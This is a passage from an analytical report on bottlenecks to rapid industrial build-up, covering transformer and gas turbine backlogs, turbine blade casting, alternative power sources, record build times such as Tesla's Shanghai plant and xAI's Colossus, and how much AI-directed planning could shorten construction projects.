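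China is in a better position. Fayyaz describes Asia and the Pacific as the world's largest manufacturing region for transformers, with an average lead time of around 12 months for large ones. Buyers everywhere waited about that long before the pandemic, so Asian factories seem to have kept up with demand. The average also covers India, Japan and South Korea, so it is only a rough guide to China. But a Chinese company that waited 12 months could order the transformer for the example fab two months after groundbreaking, 17 months later than its American competitor would have to.

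Asia's transformer output gives foreign buyers limited relief, because strong demand in China and India takes up much of it. The United States also puts tariffs on Chinese transformers and restricts their use in projects that claim federal tax credits. In a conflict with China, those imports would presumably stop.

### Breakers, cables and converter stations

A substation also needs circuit breakers, which cut off the current when there is a fault, and switchgear, the assemblies that hold breakers and switches. Switchgear took an average of 44 weeks to arrive in the second quarter of 2025, about a third as long as a power transformer. American demand for high-voltage breakers had grown 68 percent since 2019 and exceeded supply by 20 percent, according to Wood Mackenzie. Ordinary wire and cable took only about 14 weeks on average, but in a 2025 report on transmission grids, the IEA put the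 wait at two to three years for large transmission cables and more than five years for high-voltage direct-current cables. Direct current wastes less power over very long or undersea routes, but it needs a converter station at each end to change alternating current into direct current and back. Each station needs large transformers of a special design, so if they take two to four years to arrive, the station takes at least that long to open. New power plants may also have to wait for gas turbines.

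### Emergency replacements

The fastest recorded replacement of a large transformer took less than a week, using units that had already been built. In March 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the manufacturer ABB, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy tested a prototype called the Recovery Transformer (RecX). A single large transformer usually handles all three phases of the grid's power. RecX used a separate 200 MVA unit for each phase, which made each one easier to carry by road.

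Under the plan described in T&D World's *Ready to Roll*, crews in the drill were to take the three units apart, haul them 900 miles by trailer, reassemble them and connect them to the grid in under a week. DHS's *Recovery Transformer (RecX)* reports that they did it in less than six days, compared with two months or more by conventional methods.

In the trial, a transformer designed for quick transport saved about eight weeks on delivery and installation. That would shorten a 128-week wait by 6 percent for a buyer who still had to order the transformer. A buyer with RecX units already in a warehouse would wait six days in total.

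Few such warehouses exist, because a spare that fits one substation often doesn't fit the next. NIAC proposes a reserve of the most common sizes and types, which the government would fill by buying transformers whenever factories ran short of orders. This would avoid taking production slots from other buyers during a shortage, but the reserve would stay empty until factories had worked through their current orders. A state that expected attacks on its grid would have to buy spares before then.

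Ukraine had to replace transformers after Russia began systematically bombing its power system in October 2022. While waiting for new ones, the grid operator, Ukrenergo, repaired damaged units, used spares it already held and took second-hand transformers from abroad. Lithuania donated some of the second-hand units. Its grid, like Ukraine's, dates from the Soviet Union and has main lines at 330 kV, so its old transformers could go straight into Ukrainian substations. A spare from an American utility, made for 345 kV and a different frequency, could not have been used this way.

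## Gas turbines: order backlogs and the limits on output

Parts of the United States are short of power stations as well as transformers. In October 2026 dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* reported that grids and generating plants in some American regions had reached their limits, and that this had halted the construction of some data centres. New factories and data centres need firm power (power available at any hour), and in the United States the usual way to add it within a few years is to build a gas-fired power station. China has little gas and builds coal plants instead, and it started work on about 95 GW of them in 2024. A wait for gas turbines therefore matters less to a Chinese build-up than to an American one.

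A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin rows of blades that drive a generator. A simple-cycle plant turns about 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant also uses the exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine and can exceed 60 percent. A simple-cycle plant takes roughly a year and a half to build and a combined-cycle plant two to three years. A buyer who orders a large turbine today will wait longer than that just for delivery.

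### The queue in late 2026

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. GE Vernova publishes the clearest figures. Its total combines firm orders with slot reservations, in which customers pay a fee for a place in the production schedule before signing a full order. GE Vernova reported a total of 83 GW at the end of 2025, and Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* gives 122 GW nine months later.

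| End of | Orders and reservations (GW) | Delivery years |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 55 | |
| September 2025 | 62 | Most slots sold through 2028 |
| December 2025 | 83 | |
| March 2026 | 100 | |
| June 2026 | 116 | Reservations open for 2031 |
| September 2026 | 122 | |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Over 130 | Slots on sale for 2030 to 2032 |
| December 2027 (forecast) | At least 150 | Sold out through 2032 |

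The delivery years for 2025 come from Particle News. Those for the summer of 2026 come from Martucci (2026), *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, and those in the last two rows come from MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*. Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards* confirms the two forecasts in gigawatts.

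These figures also give a rough estimate of GE Vernova's output. The company signed contracts for 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*, but the total rose by only 39 GW. If nobody cancelled, it delivered about 13 GW in that time, or 17 GW a year. At that rate, clearing 122 GW would take seven years. The company plans to be able to make 30 GW a year by 2030, a rate that would clear it in four. A customer who signed in December 2026 could choose delivery dates between 2030 and 2032, a wait of about four to six years.

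GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors that 150 GW under contract at the end of 2027 would mean the company was sold out through 2032. That would require it to ship an average of 30 GW a year from 2028 to 2032. Since it won't reach 30 GW a year until 2030, it would have to ship well over that amount in later years. Strazik said he was not capping output at 30 GW.

An increase from 17 GW to 30 GW in four years is growth of about 15 percent a year, a rate that doubles output in five years. ASML plans to double its output of EUV machines in about half that time. GE Vernova expects that by the end of 2027 it will have installed roughly 80 percent of the factory equipment it needs, MarketBeat reports, and a new machine typically takes 6 to 12 months to reach its planned output.

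Some buyers may drop out of the queue. Of the 150 GW that Strazik forecasts, about 60 GW would be reservations. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, has ordered just under 8 GW for a single site in Ohio, and in November 2026 it booked a $3.7 billion charge after revising its supply plans for data-centre projects, including that one. Strazik said that nothing had changed in the near term and that GE Vernova had already collected more than half the contract's value. If SoftBank withdrew, the factory would have about four months of free capacity in 2028 and 2029, at 25 GW a year, so other buyers would get their turbines at most four months sooner.

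Siemens Energy's order backlog stood at €164 billion in November 2026, against yearly revenue of €44.2 billion, according to dpa's *4,1 Milliarden*. That is 3.7 years of revenue, but the backlog covers the whole company, including transformers, wind turbines and service contracts that run for decades. Gas orders rose 46 percent in a year to €32.8 billion, according to the Turkish report *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*. The company expects revenue to grow 14 to 16 percent in its next financial year, cash.ch's *Hoher Strombedarf* reports. Some of that growth will come from higher prices, so physical output will probably grow more slowly. Mitsubishi Heavy's chief executive said in 2025 that the company would double its turbine capacity within two years, a faster plan than either rival's.

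Customers worldwide ordered 846 gas turbines totalling about 100 GW in 2025, up from 399 turbines and 58 GW the year before. The average turbine shrank from 146 to 119 MW, probably because buyers who couldn't get a large one took several small ones. These figures come from The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*, which also reports Wood Mackenzie's estimate that the average lead time rose from about two years in 2021 to almost five in 2025. Wood Mackenzie expects lead times to start falling by 2027. GE Vernova's forecast suggests they won't for its customers, because a buyer arriving at the end of 2027 would wait at least five years if every slot through 2032 were taken.

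### Blades, vanes and forgings

The parts that limit production are in the hot section, just behind the flame. Rotating blades there drive the shaft, and fixed vanes between them steer the gas. In the newest machines the gas reaches about 1,600 °C, some 300 degrees above the melting point of the nickel alloy in the blades. The blades survive because air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating covers the outside. They must also withstand the stretching force of spinning 50 or 60 times a second.

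Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and under heat and load it slowly gives way along the boundaries between them, so foundries cast each blade in the hottest rows as a single crystal. They make a ceramic core in the shape of the cooling channels, mould wax around it, coat the wax in more ceramic and melt the wax out. Then they pour in the alloy under vacuum and lower the mould out of the furnace, so the metal freezes from the bottom up. A narrow spiral passage at the base lets only one crystal through, which grows to fill the mould.

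The foundry can't lower the mould much faster, because if the metal freezes too quickly or unevenly, new crystals form and the blade has to be scrapped. At three millimetres a minute, a blade 30 centimetres long takes an hour and 40 minutes to freeze. The foundry can cast several blades in one mould and run more furnaces, but each furnace needs the same careful control. After casting, workers dissolve the core out with chemicals and X-ray each blade to check its crystal and wall thickness.

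Only a few companies can cast blades at the quality that turbine makers need. The largest are the American firms Howmet and Precision Castparts, which also cast blades for jet engines, so an air force that wanted more aircraft would compete with new power stations for the same furnaces. Older power stations add to the demand because many of the turbines installed around 2000 are now due for major overhauls, according to The Vanguard USA, and an overhaul often requires new blades.

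The rotor needs large forgings, which are heavy pieces of metal shaped in presses. AllMind AI's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code*, a summary of a trade magazine article, puts the lead times for rotor forgings and hot-section blades at several years. Workshop slides from HPC4EI (2026), a US Department of Energy programme, list gas turbines among the machines with long lead times for castings. The United States is poorly placed to make more at home. In 2023 a researcher at the department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory said that American suppliers could no longer provide small batches of castings and forgings heavier than 100 or 200 pounds. He was discussing steam turbines, but the foundries that closed or moved abroad served both industries.

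Qualifying a new foundry to cast turbine blades would take two to three years if the turbine maker did the steps one after another. The foundry first spends months making moulds and cores, then casts trial blades, which engineers cut open and inspect. Machines then pull samples at high temperature until they stretch or break. A 10,000-hour test lasts 14 months. Engineers can shorten it by raising the temperature and estimating how the metal would behave in normal service, but the estimate gets worse the more they raise it. Finally, the maker may want to inspect a set of blades after 8,000 hours in a real turbine, which takes 11 months. Running the steps in parallel might save a year, at the risk of scrapping thousands of blades if a late test failed.

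AI could help most by raising yield, the share of cast blades that pass inspection. A foundry that raised its yield from 70 to 85 percent would ship 21 percent more blades without adding furnaces. Edgar Lara-Curzio, who chaired a 2026 workshop on turbine supply at Oak Ridge, said better yields were an immediate need until the United States builds more factories. A computer model that predicted how the metal would freeze in a new mould could also reduce the rounds of trial casting.

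3D printing could replace some castings. Oak Ridge and Siemens have printed large steam turbine blades, and the workshop's participants recommended printing for tooling, repairs and parts with complicated cooling channels. But printed metal usually contains many crystals, so it can't yet replace the cast blades in the hottest rows.

Raw materials are another weak point. The workshop report lists cobalt, yttrium, hafnium, rhenium and tungsten carbide among the specialty materials needed for alloys and coatings. Yttrium goes into the ceramic coating. China supplies most of the world's yttrium and restricted exports of it in April 2025, so an American build-up aimed at China would need another source.

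### Why the makers expand slowly

Turbine makers have been through a similar boom before. In the late 1990s several American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and independent power companies ordered turbines in bulk. American developers brought 57 GW of gas-fired capacity online in 2002, more than in any year since. Then power prices fell, gas prices rose, and lenders lost confidence after the energy trader Enron collapsed. By 2006 developers were adding only about 10 GW a year, and two of the largest, Mirant and Calpine, had gone bankrupt.

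Turbine makers had a second bad decade in the 2010s as solar and wind became cheap. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world would buy about 110 large gas turbines a year, while factories could make about 400. Siemens announced 6,900 job cuts, mostly in its power businesses, and GE announced 12,000 in its power division a few weeks later. The managers who now decide how many factories to build remember this, and some of the workers who lost their jobs were casting and machining specialists, whom the industry now needs.

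Bobby Noble of the Electric Power Research Institute argued in Utility Dive in March 2026 that this boom differs from the one around 2000 because demand now comes from data centres, factories, electrification and the replacement of old plants all at once, rather than from one sector. GE Vernova's customer list partly supports this, since only about 20 percent of its roughly 100 gas buyers run data centres. But large cloud companies held about a third of its paid reservations in late 2025, and many utilities are ordering turbines to supply data centres. A fall in AI spending would therefore remove more orders than the customer list suggests.

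Even a very long order book doesn't remove the risk of building a new factory. A casting plant that opened in 2030 might need ten years of steady work to pay for itself, but GE Vernova's orders run only to 2032. Christian Bruch, the head of Siemens Energy, said in November that he wanted to use the chance to grow continuously and so avoid restructuring later. High prices also make it easier for turbine makers to delay expansion, as they do for transformer makers. Noble found that the average price of a gas turbine rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months.

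A government could take on this risk by promising to buy turbines for ten or fifteen years, much as NIAC proposes for transformers, but extra blades would still not arrive until the industry had built and qualified new foundries.

### Ways round the queue

Some buyers avoid the wait by choosing another supplier. Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the United States as the shortage opens the market to more companies. In October 2025 South Korea's Doosan Enerbility sold two 380 MW turbines to an American technology company for delivery by the end of 2026, a wait of about 14 months. Doosan's turbines have been in service for far fewer years than GE's. As with transformers, buyers who accept a less proven maker can get their equipment years sooner, but only while that maker has spare capacity. Other buyers switch to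 a different kind of machine.

| Option | Approximate wait | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Small and aircraft-derived turbines | 18 to 36 months | Use up to 50 percent more gas |
| Piston engines | 1 to 2 years | Many machines to maintain |
| Fuel cells | Under a year for 100 MW or less | High price, cells that wear out |
| Upgrades of existing turbines | Months, once the parts arrive | Limited number of sites |
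| Solar panels with batteries | 1 to 2 years | Land, and weak output in winter |

Aircraft-derived turbines are jet engines that drive a generator. They arrive nearly complete, so crews can start them within weeks of delivery. Most run without a steam turbine and so need about one and a half times as much gas as a combined-cycle plant for the same electricity. Buyers who can't get larger turbines have turned to these sizes. Orders for turbines under 20 MW set a record in 2025, according to AllMind AI, and data centres compete with utilities for machines of 30 to 100 MW. GE Vernova told investors that demand for its aircraft-derived models was strong and that it was matching their production to orders, according to StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. These turbines also need cast blades, so a large shift towards them would put more pressure on the foundries. The American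 company ProEnergy gets round this by rebuilding used airliner engines.

Elon Musk's company xAI used small turbines to open its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, before the local grid could supply enough power. By the spring of 2025 an environmental group had counted 35 of them on the site, with a combined capacity of more than 400 MW. The company installed them without air permits, arguing that they were temporary, and the county approved 15 that July. Residents objected to the pollution. Bruch said in November that with some installations one had to ask whether generating power this way made sense, given the noise and environmental damage. A government in a hurry could overrule such objections, so installing small turbines would be easier for a state than it was for xAI.

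Gas-burning piston engines work like a lorry's engine and produce up to about 20 MW each. They need no single-crystal blades, and the factories that make them also make engines for ships and mines. In 2025 the power supplier VoltaGrid agreed to provide 2.3 GW of them for data centres run by Oracle, the software company. A plant of that size needs hundreds of engines and a permanent crew to change their oil and spark plugs. Some American data centres also run partly on diesel generators, which are easy to buy but expensive to fuel.

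Fuel cells turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction, without burning it. The American maker Bloom Energy says it can supply 50 MW within 90 days, and Oracle has bought its units. Fuel cells are expensive, and the cells wear out after roughly five years. Bloom aimed to be able to make 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, about an eighth of what GE Vernova ships, so fuel cells can help individual sites but cannot power a whole national expansion.

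Upgrading existing power stations may be the quickest way to get more power. The Electric Power Research Institute found that better blades and controls could raise the output of some units by more than 10 percent. These upgrades don't require a new site, pipeline or grid connection unless the extra power exceeds what the old connection can carry. However, the parts come from the same foundries as those for new turbines, and Strazik said that GE Vernova might sometimes put new turbines ahead of upgrades.

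Solar panels with batteries need no turbine parts. In a sunny desert, panels produce about a quarter of their rated output on average. To supply 1 GW around the clock, a plant would need a little over 4 GW of panels and about 15 GWh of batteries to cover the night, on roughly 100 square kilometres of land. The world's battery-cell factories could make 15 GWh in less than two days at their nameplate capacity, and crews can lay panels in many places at once. To keep up that supply through winter and long cloudy spells, the plant would need either several times as many panels or some gas engines in reserve.

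China is much better placed than the United States to use this option, because it makes most of the world's solar panels and battery cells. It installed 277 GW of solar capacity in 2024. In China's climate, those panels produce an average of about 40 GW, more than twice the gas turbine capacity GE Vernova ships in a year.

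## The fastest builds and what AI direction could shorten

Equipment queues explain only part of the wait for a new plant, and a few builders have opened very large sites within a year. Forecasters who expect AI to speed up industry rely on those cases, which need to be compared with ordinary build times.

### How long ordinary plants take

Economists have measured build times since at least 1960, because the delay between an investment decision and a working plant affects booms and recessions. *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012) summarises older studies by Mayer, Krainer and Montgomery and adds its own data. *The Facts About Time-to-Build* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) collects dates for new plants from newspapers and trade journals. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2024) uses a database of large projects in India.

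| Study | Projects | Period measured | Typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer, 1960 | New industrial plants and extensions | Start of planning to completion | 22 months (7 planning, 15 building) |
| Krainer, 1968 | Industrial projects | Board approval to completion | 2 to 3 years |
| Montgomery, 1995 | Non-residential buildings, 1961–91 | Start of construction to completion | 17 months |
| Koeva Brooks | New plants | Announcement to end of construction | About 2 years |
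| Millar and colleagues | American offices, shops, hotels and warehouses | Start of planning to start of construction | 17 months |
| Fernandes and Rigato | Indian projects of all kinds | Announcement to completion | 2.5 years |

Two years from announcement to finished building is therefore a fair base rate for a factory. None of these figures includes the ramp-up.

Koeva Brooks found that the two-year build time hardly varied with the size of the project or the state of the economy, and that only 9 percent of companies delayed or abandoned their plans. Size has some effect in the Indian data, where a project that costs 1 percent more takes 0.18 percent longer, so one that costs ten times as much takes about 50 percent longer. One in ten of the Indian projects took ten years or more. These figures cover only completed projects.

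Planning takes up more of the time than Mayer's seven months suggest. The 17-month average that Millar and colleagues found comes from about 82,000 projects between 1999 and 2010, and it rises to more than 28 months when projects are weighted by cost. It also leaves out the time before the developer hired an architect, which typically added five months in the few thousand cases where both dates were known. The data cover offices and warehouses rather than factories, but factories also need architects and permits.

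In the most recent estimates, Denain and Rivière say a factory takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine with unlimited money, and two years or more in most Western countries. They call Tesla's Shanghai plant one of the better reference points for these estimates, so its construction dates matter a good deal.

### Tesla in Shanghai

Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory makes cars, not battery cells. The two build times people quote for it, 168 days and eight months, both understate how long the project took.

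| Milestone | Date | Months from groundbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla and the city sign an agreement | July 2018 | −6 |
| Site preparation starts | December 2018 | −1 |
| Groundbreaking | 7 January 2019 | 0 |
| First buildings pass inspection | 19 August 2019 | 7 |
| Tesla reports trial cars | 23 October 2019 | 9.5 |
| Production of cars for sale starts | December 2019 | 11 |
| Official start of operation | January 2020 | 12 |

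The 168 days are working days. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019), the state news agency Xinhua counted them from the permits to the connection of the plant's electricity. That is nearly eight months at five working days a week, or about six and a half at six. Forecasters who read the figure as calendar days get five and a half months. The count also ends before the plant made a car for sale.

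Denain and Rivière give eight months from groundbreaking to trial cars. Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) says that the plant took ten months from groundbreaking until it was ready for production. Some trial cars may have come off the line weeks before Tesla reported them, but ten months is the better figure for the time until the plant could start work. That is slightly longer than the six to nine months that Denain and Rivière consider possible.

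When the first buildings passed inspection in August, much of the assembly equipment was still to come (Liao 2019, *Tesla's Shanghai Gigafactory Wraps Up First Phase on Path to Finish Line*). By October Tesla was running the presses, body shop, paint shop and final assembly line on a trial basis, but it didn't yet have its manufacturing licence. By the end of the year it had made just under 1,000 cars for customers (Tesla 2020), about two days' output at the installed capacity of 150,000 cars a year.

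Tesla also left several things for later. Its *Q4 and FY2019 Update* (2020) says the plant began making its own battery packs only at the very end of 2019, although the other processes were running as expected. Other companies made the cells. The installed capacity of 150,000 cars was well below the 250,000 that The B1M (2019), a construction media company, had given as the first phase's maximum. When the first phase opened, crews were already building a second one for another model.

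The state helped at almost every step. Chinese lenders provided much of the money, including two loan facilities worth 11.25 billion yuan (Tesla, 2019). The city leased Tesla the land in return for promises about investment and tax. A Morningstar analyst told Bloomberg Businessweek he was surprised by how fast officials approved the project. The government also let Tesla become the first foreign carmaker to own its plant outright, and exempted its cars from a 10 percent sales tax.

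Before Shanghai, Tesla had also spent a painful year or more learning to make the same car in California, where it had to replace some automated processes with manual ones. It attributed its speed in Shanghai partly to those lessons. The Shanghai line cost about 65 percent less per unit of capacity than the American one, so building quickly didn't make it expensive by Tesla's standards.

Tesla broke ground in May 2024 on a second Shanghai plant, which makes large batteries for power grids. The plant opened nine months later, three months less than the car plant took, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Tesla battery Megafactory in Shanghai launches production* (2025). The product is simpler than a car, but the result suggests that the first build wasn't a fluke.

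Tesla was slower in Germany. In January 2020 it expected its plant near Berlin to deliver cars in 2021. The first customers got theirs in March 2022, about two years after crews began clearing the site and in the same month as the final environmental permit. Although Tesla had already built the Shanghai plant, it took about twice as long near Berlin, which fits the estimates for China and the West.

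### xAI's Colossus data centre

In September 2024 Elon Musk announced that xAI had brought Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, online. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). Colossus was one of the largest clusters in the world at the time.

Counting back 122 days from the announcement gives a start in early May, but it isn't clear what started then. *Fortune* wrote that xAI didn't pick the site until June. *The Factory That Changed Everything*, an online newsletter, says a company called Phoenix bought the building in December 2023 and xAI worked there for six months before the public heard of it. If so, the project took about nine months. The newsletter is a weak source for this, since a purchase by Phoenix doesn't show when xAI's crews arrived.

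The building was a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had left empty. *The Factory That Changed Everything* points out that it already had an industrial electricity supply and floors strong enough for heavy computer racks. xAI therefore skipped the site search, the foundations and the shell, which take up most of the first year in the example schedule for a fab.

It also did not wait for full grid power. The existing connection supplied 8 MW, and the local utility agreed in July 2024 to raise this to 50 MW and later to 150 MW. A cluster of 100,000 such chips needs roughly 150 MW, so the grid could have supplied at most a third of the load in the first weeks. Portable gas turbines that xAI ran without air permits made up much of the difference, according to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist.

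The newsletter adds that xAI built the first substation itself in 97 days, which is possible only if the transformers are already available. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* credits the utility, the city and the county with unusually close cooperation. The chamber is a business lobby that worked to attract xAI, but the speed of the utility's approval supports its account.

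Installing the computers was fast. Nvidia says that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Lockwood. The racks are thousands of nearly identical units that their makers have already tested, so crews can install them in parallel. A data centre also has no production yield to raise, so its computers reach close to their full output as soon as they run.

xAI then doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips in roughly 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. It used the same method for Colossus 2, starting with the purchase of a warehouse in March 2025. By late August SemiAnalysis (2025), a research firm, counted enough chillers on the site to cool about 200 MW of computers. It estimated that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to build as much. Their site in Texas was open land, so part of xAI's lead came from buying a building.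 But xAI was already working in its second building, and a rival could have bought a warehouse too. Some of the difference must be due to urgency and a willingness to take risks with power.

### Why the fastest case misleads

A record build time is an extreme result, and it will get shorter as a country builds more plants, even if the country gets no better at building them. Suppose that plants typically take 24 months to build and that two thirds of them take between 17 and 34 months. If build times follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the fastest of 100 plants will take about 10 months, and the fastest of 1,000 will take a little under eight.

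The way companies report record build times adds to the bias. Tesla and xAI had an incentive to publicise the shortest true figure, and journalists repeat the most striking number. Slower builds, such as a plant that took 26 months, get less publicity.

Priority is the hardest part of these fast builds to copy. Shanghai's officials could rush one foreign plant through its approvals, and Memphis could reserve 150 MW for one customer. If a state tried to build 200 plants at once, each would compete with the others for inspectors, electricians and transformers. The build time of one favoured plant is therefore a poor guide to how long each plant would take in a mass build-up.

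The fast cases still show that a skilled builder with money and official backing can finish a car plant in one year instead of two. In China the record is also close to the norm, because a typical factory there takes 10 to 12 months. The Shanghai car plant is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast China can build many assembly plants, but a poor guide to how fast the United States could build any plant or how fast anyone could build a fab.

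### Which delays cheap intelligence would remove

How much AI could shorten a project depends on what people are waiting for at each stage. The hypothetical plant below takes 48 months. The company orders its machines in month 8, when the design is finished, and they arrive in month 26, just as the building is ready.

| Stage | Months | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 3 | Thinking, uncertainty about demand |
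| Design | 5 | Thinking |
| Permits | 4 | Queues at agencies, legal waiting periods |
| Building work | 14 | Labour, physical processes |
| Machine supply | 18, alongside other stages | Queues |
| Commissioning | 8 | Labour, experiment |
| Yield learning | 14 | Experiment, physical processes |

An AI could shorten the decision to build by comparing sites, costs and suppliers in an afternoon. But companies also hesitate because they don't know whether customers will want the product, and Millar and colleagues note that abandoning a project becomes very costly once construction has started. Waiting for better information is then sensible, even for a very capable board. AI would improve the forecast but wouldn't remove the uncertainty.

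AI should help most at the design stage, since nearly all the work is drawing, calculating and checking. But some of that work depends on outside information, such as the results of site drilling or the dimensions of a machine that the supplier is still changing. AI would also help less if a company already has a design. Tesla, for example, built its second Model 3 production line largely from what it had learned on the first.

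An AI could write a permit application overnight, and another could help the agency review it. AI could not shorten a notice period set by law, or a wildlife survey that has to cover the breeding season. Millar and colleagues found that local regulation explains part of the difference in planning times between American cities. Planning times were longest in California and the Northeast, so a developer can save time now by building elsewhere.

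Construction crews lose many hours waiting for materials, for drawings or for another crew to get out of the way, and a good AI manager could recover some of that time. But pouring concrete and letting it harden, lifting steel and pulling cable still take workers and time. In the McKinsey example, better tracking saved eight weeks.

**Machine supply.** AI could order machines early, as in the battery plant example, and redesign the plant around ones that are easier to get. There would still be a queue for any hard-to-get machines the plant needed.

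During **commissioning**, engineers install the machines, connect them and find the faults that stop them working together. An AI with the manuals and sensor readings of every machine might diagnose in minutes a fault that now takes days, but technicians would still have to fit the new part. The length of this stage depends heavily on the product. It took 19 days for the first racks in Memphis, about two months from trial cars to cars for sale in Shanghai, and most of two years at TSMC's first fab in Arizona.

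**Yield learning.** As in fabs and cell plants today, AI could reduce the number of trials but not the time that each one takes.

### The arithmetic of a shorter project

If AI eliminated the first three stages, which take up a quarter of the project, the total time would fall from 48 months to 36, making the project only 1.33 times as fast. In general, removing a share *p* of the project's time makes it 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, so the builder has to remove half of the time to double the speed. Computer engineers know a version of this rule as Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a task that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole task can get.

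People who expect more from AI reply that a better plan also speeds up the rest of the project, because it lets stages overlap and lets crews work day and night without getting in each other's way. The next table adds these changes to the invented project one at a time. The last column assumes the company orders its machines on the first day and they still take 18 months to arrive.

| Changes so far | Months if machines are there when needed | Months if machines take 18 months |
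|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 48 |
| AI removes all the planning time | 36 | 40 |
| Crews work day and night, so building takes 8 months instead of 14 | 30 | 40 |
| Crews install machines during the last 4 months of building | 26 | 40 |
| Engineers start yield learning 4 months before commissioning ends | 22 | 36 |

The reply is correct in the middle column. Overlap and night work save 14 months, more than the 12 saved by removing the planning, and the whole project becomes 2.2 times as fast. But this depends heavily on supply. In the last column, with an 18-month wait for machines, building faster saves no time, and all the changes together make the project only 1.33 times as fast.

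Good builders already do much of this. The example fab schedule saves 13 months by overlapping steps, and crews in Shanghai worked several shifts, according to the Wikipedia article *Gigafactory Shanghai*. That leaves less time for AI to save on such projects. A site that runs three shifts also needs about three times as many workers as a site that runs one, and better planning can't supply electricians if the region doesn't have them.

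Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could ease the shortage of workers by raising physical output about tenfold before robots take over the manual work. They multiply three gains. AI coaching would bring most workers up to the level of the best, doubling output. Better organisation would bring most firms up to the level of the best, tripling it. People whose desk jobs had disappeared would move into manual work, doubling it again.

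Each factor is uncertain, and the whole calculation is presented as a rough note. The threefold gap between the best firms and the average probably reflects better machines and products as well as better management, and AI couldn't provide those machines or products by giving instructions. A former accountant also wouldn't become a pipefitter in a month, even with an AI guiding them through an earpiece.

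Even if the tenfold figure were right, it would apply to total output, not to the length of one project. If construction crews got six times as much done per hour, the product of the first two gains, they still could not finish a 14-month building in ten weeks, because concrete needs time to harden and only so many people fit on a site. They could, however, work on several buildings at once. Most of the gain from AI management would then appear as more plants under construction, each taking somewhat less time than today. That would help a state with plenty of time more than one in a hurry.

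### What speed costs

Builders could often go faster now if they paid more, so an ordinary build time is partly a choice. Fernandes and Rigato tested this using central bank audits in India that, from 2015, forced some banks to set aside more money for bad loans and left them with less to lend. Companies that depended on those banks suddenly needed cash sooner. If technology alone determined build times, this should not have changed how fast they finished their projects.

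Companies that were one standard deviation more exposed to the shock were 6 percent more likely to finish a project in the next quarter, and they started 7.5 percent fewer new ones. They sped up projects that were nearly complete and slowed those they had just begun. The effect is modest and doesn't show how much faster a company could build if it spent without limit, but it shows that companies could build somewhat faster than they had been.

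Fernandes and Rigato explain the result with a model in which each further speed-up costs more than the one before. Suppose a plant costs $1 billion and takes 24 months to build at the normal pace. Saving the first month costs $5 million, and each further month costs 25 percent more than the last. A company that earns $20 million from each month of earlier production will save seven months, because the eighth would cost $24 million. It pays about $75 million in total.

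Now suppose that a government at war values each month at $200 million. It will pay about $870 million to save 17 months, which nearly doubles the price of the plant and gets it built in seven months. Valuing time ten times as highly saves ten more months, without any help from AI. In reality, physical limits would probably keep the government from saving that much time, and the months saved on one plant would often come from taking crews off another.

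AI would matter here if it made acceleration cheaper. Much of the extra cost of haste comes from mistakes, rework and idle crews, which good coordination prevents. If each further month saved cost 15 percent more than the last, instead of 25 percent, the company in the example would save ten months instead of seven, for about $100 million. Davidson and Hadshar still expect very large penalties for building in weeks what now takes a year or two, and they doubt today's technology could do it.

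Tesla's Shanghai plant was fast and cheap to build compared with the company's first attempt, which was in a country with higher building costs. We don't know what the Shanghai plant would have cost at a slower pace, so it may not be an exception to this trade-off.

### Whether AI tools have shortened a project yet

There is little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 that AI tools have shortened permitting, design or construction on a real project. The closest case is faster computation of chip masks, which has not made fabs open sooner. Builders with good recent results credit other factors. C.C. Wei attributed TSMC's confidence about Arizona to experience, much as Tesla had done in Shanghai.

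The absence of evidence means less than it might seem to, because plants that opened by 2026 mostly reflect the far weaker AI tools of 2023 and earlier. At the ordinary pace, a Western plant designed with the AI models of early 2026 would open in 2028.

The spread of computers gives a hint of how much AI could shorten build times. Mayer found 22 months from planning to completion in 1960, when most engineers worked with slide rules. Koeva Brooks found about two years in 2000, after computers had taken over the calculations and much of the drawing. Computers certainly didn't halve build times, but they may have kept them from growing, since plants became more complicated and rules stricter in between. The two studies also measure slightly different things. The comparison can't settle how much time AI would save, because AI that can also manage, negotiate and schedule would replace far more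 of the work than computers did.

If AI is making a difference, the effect should appear first in planning. Repeating the study by Millar and colleagues for projects that started after 2025 could show, well before the plants opened, whether planning time had begun to fall from 17 months.

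## From construction times to growth rates

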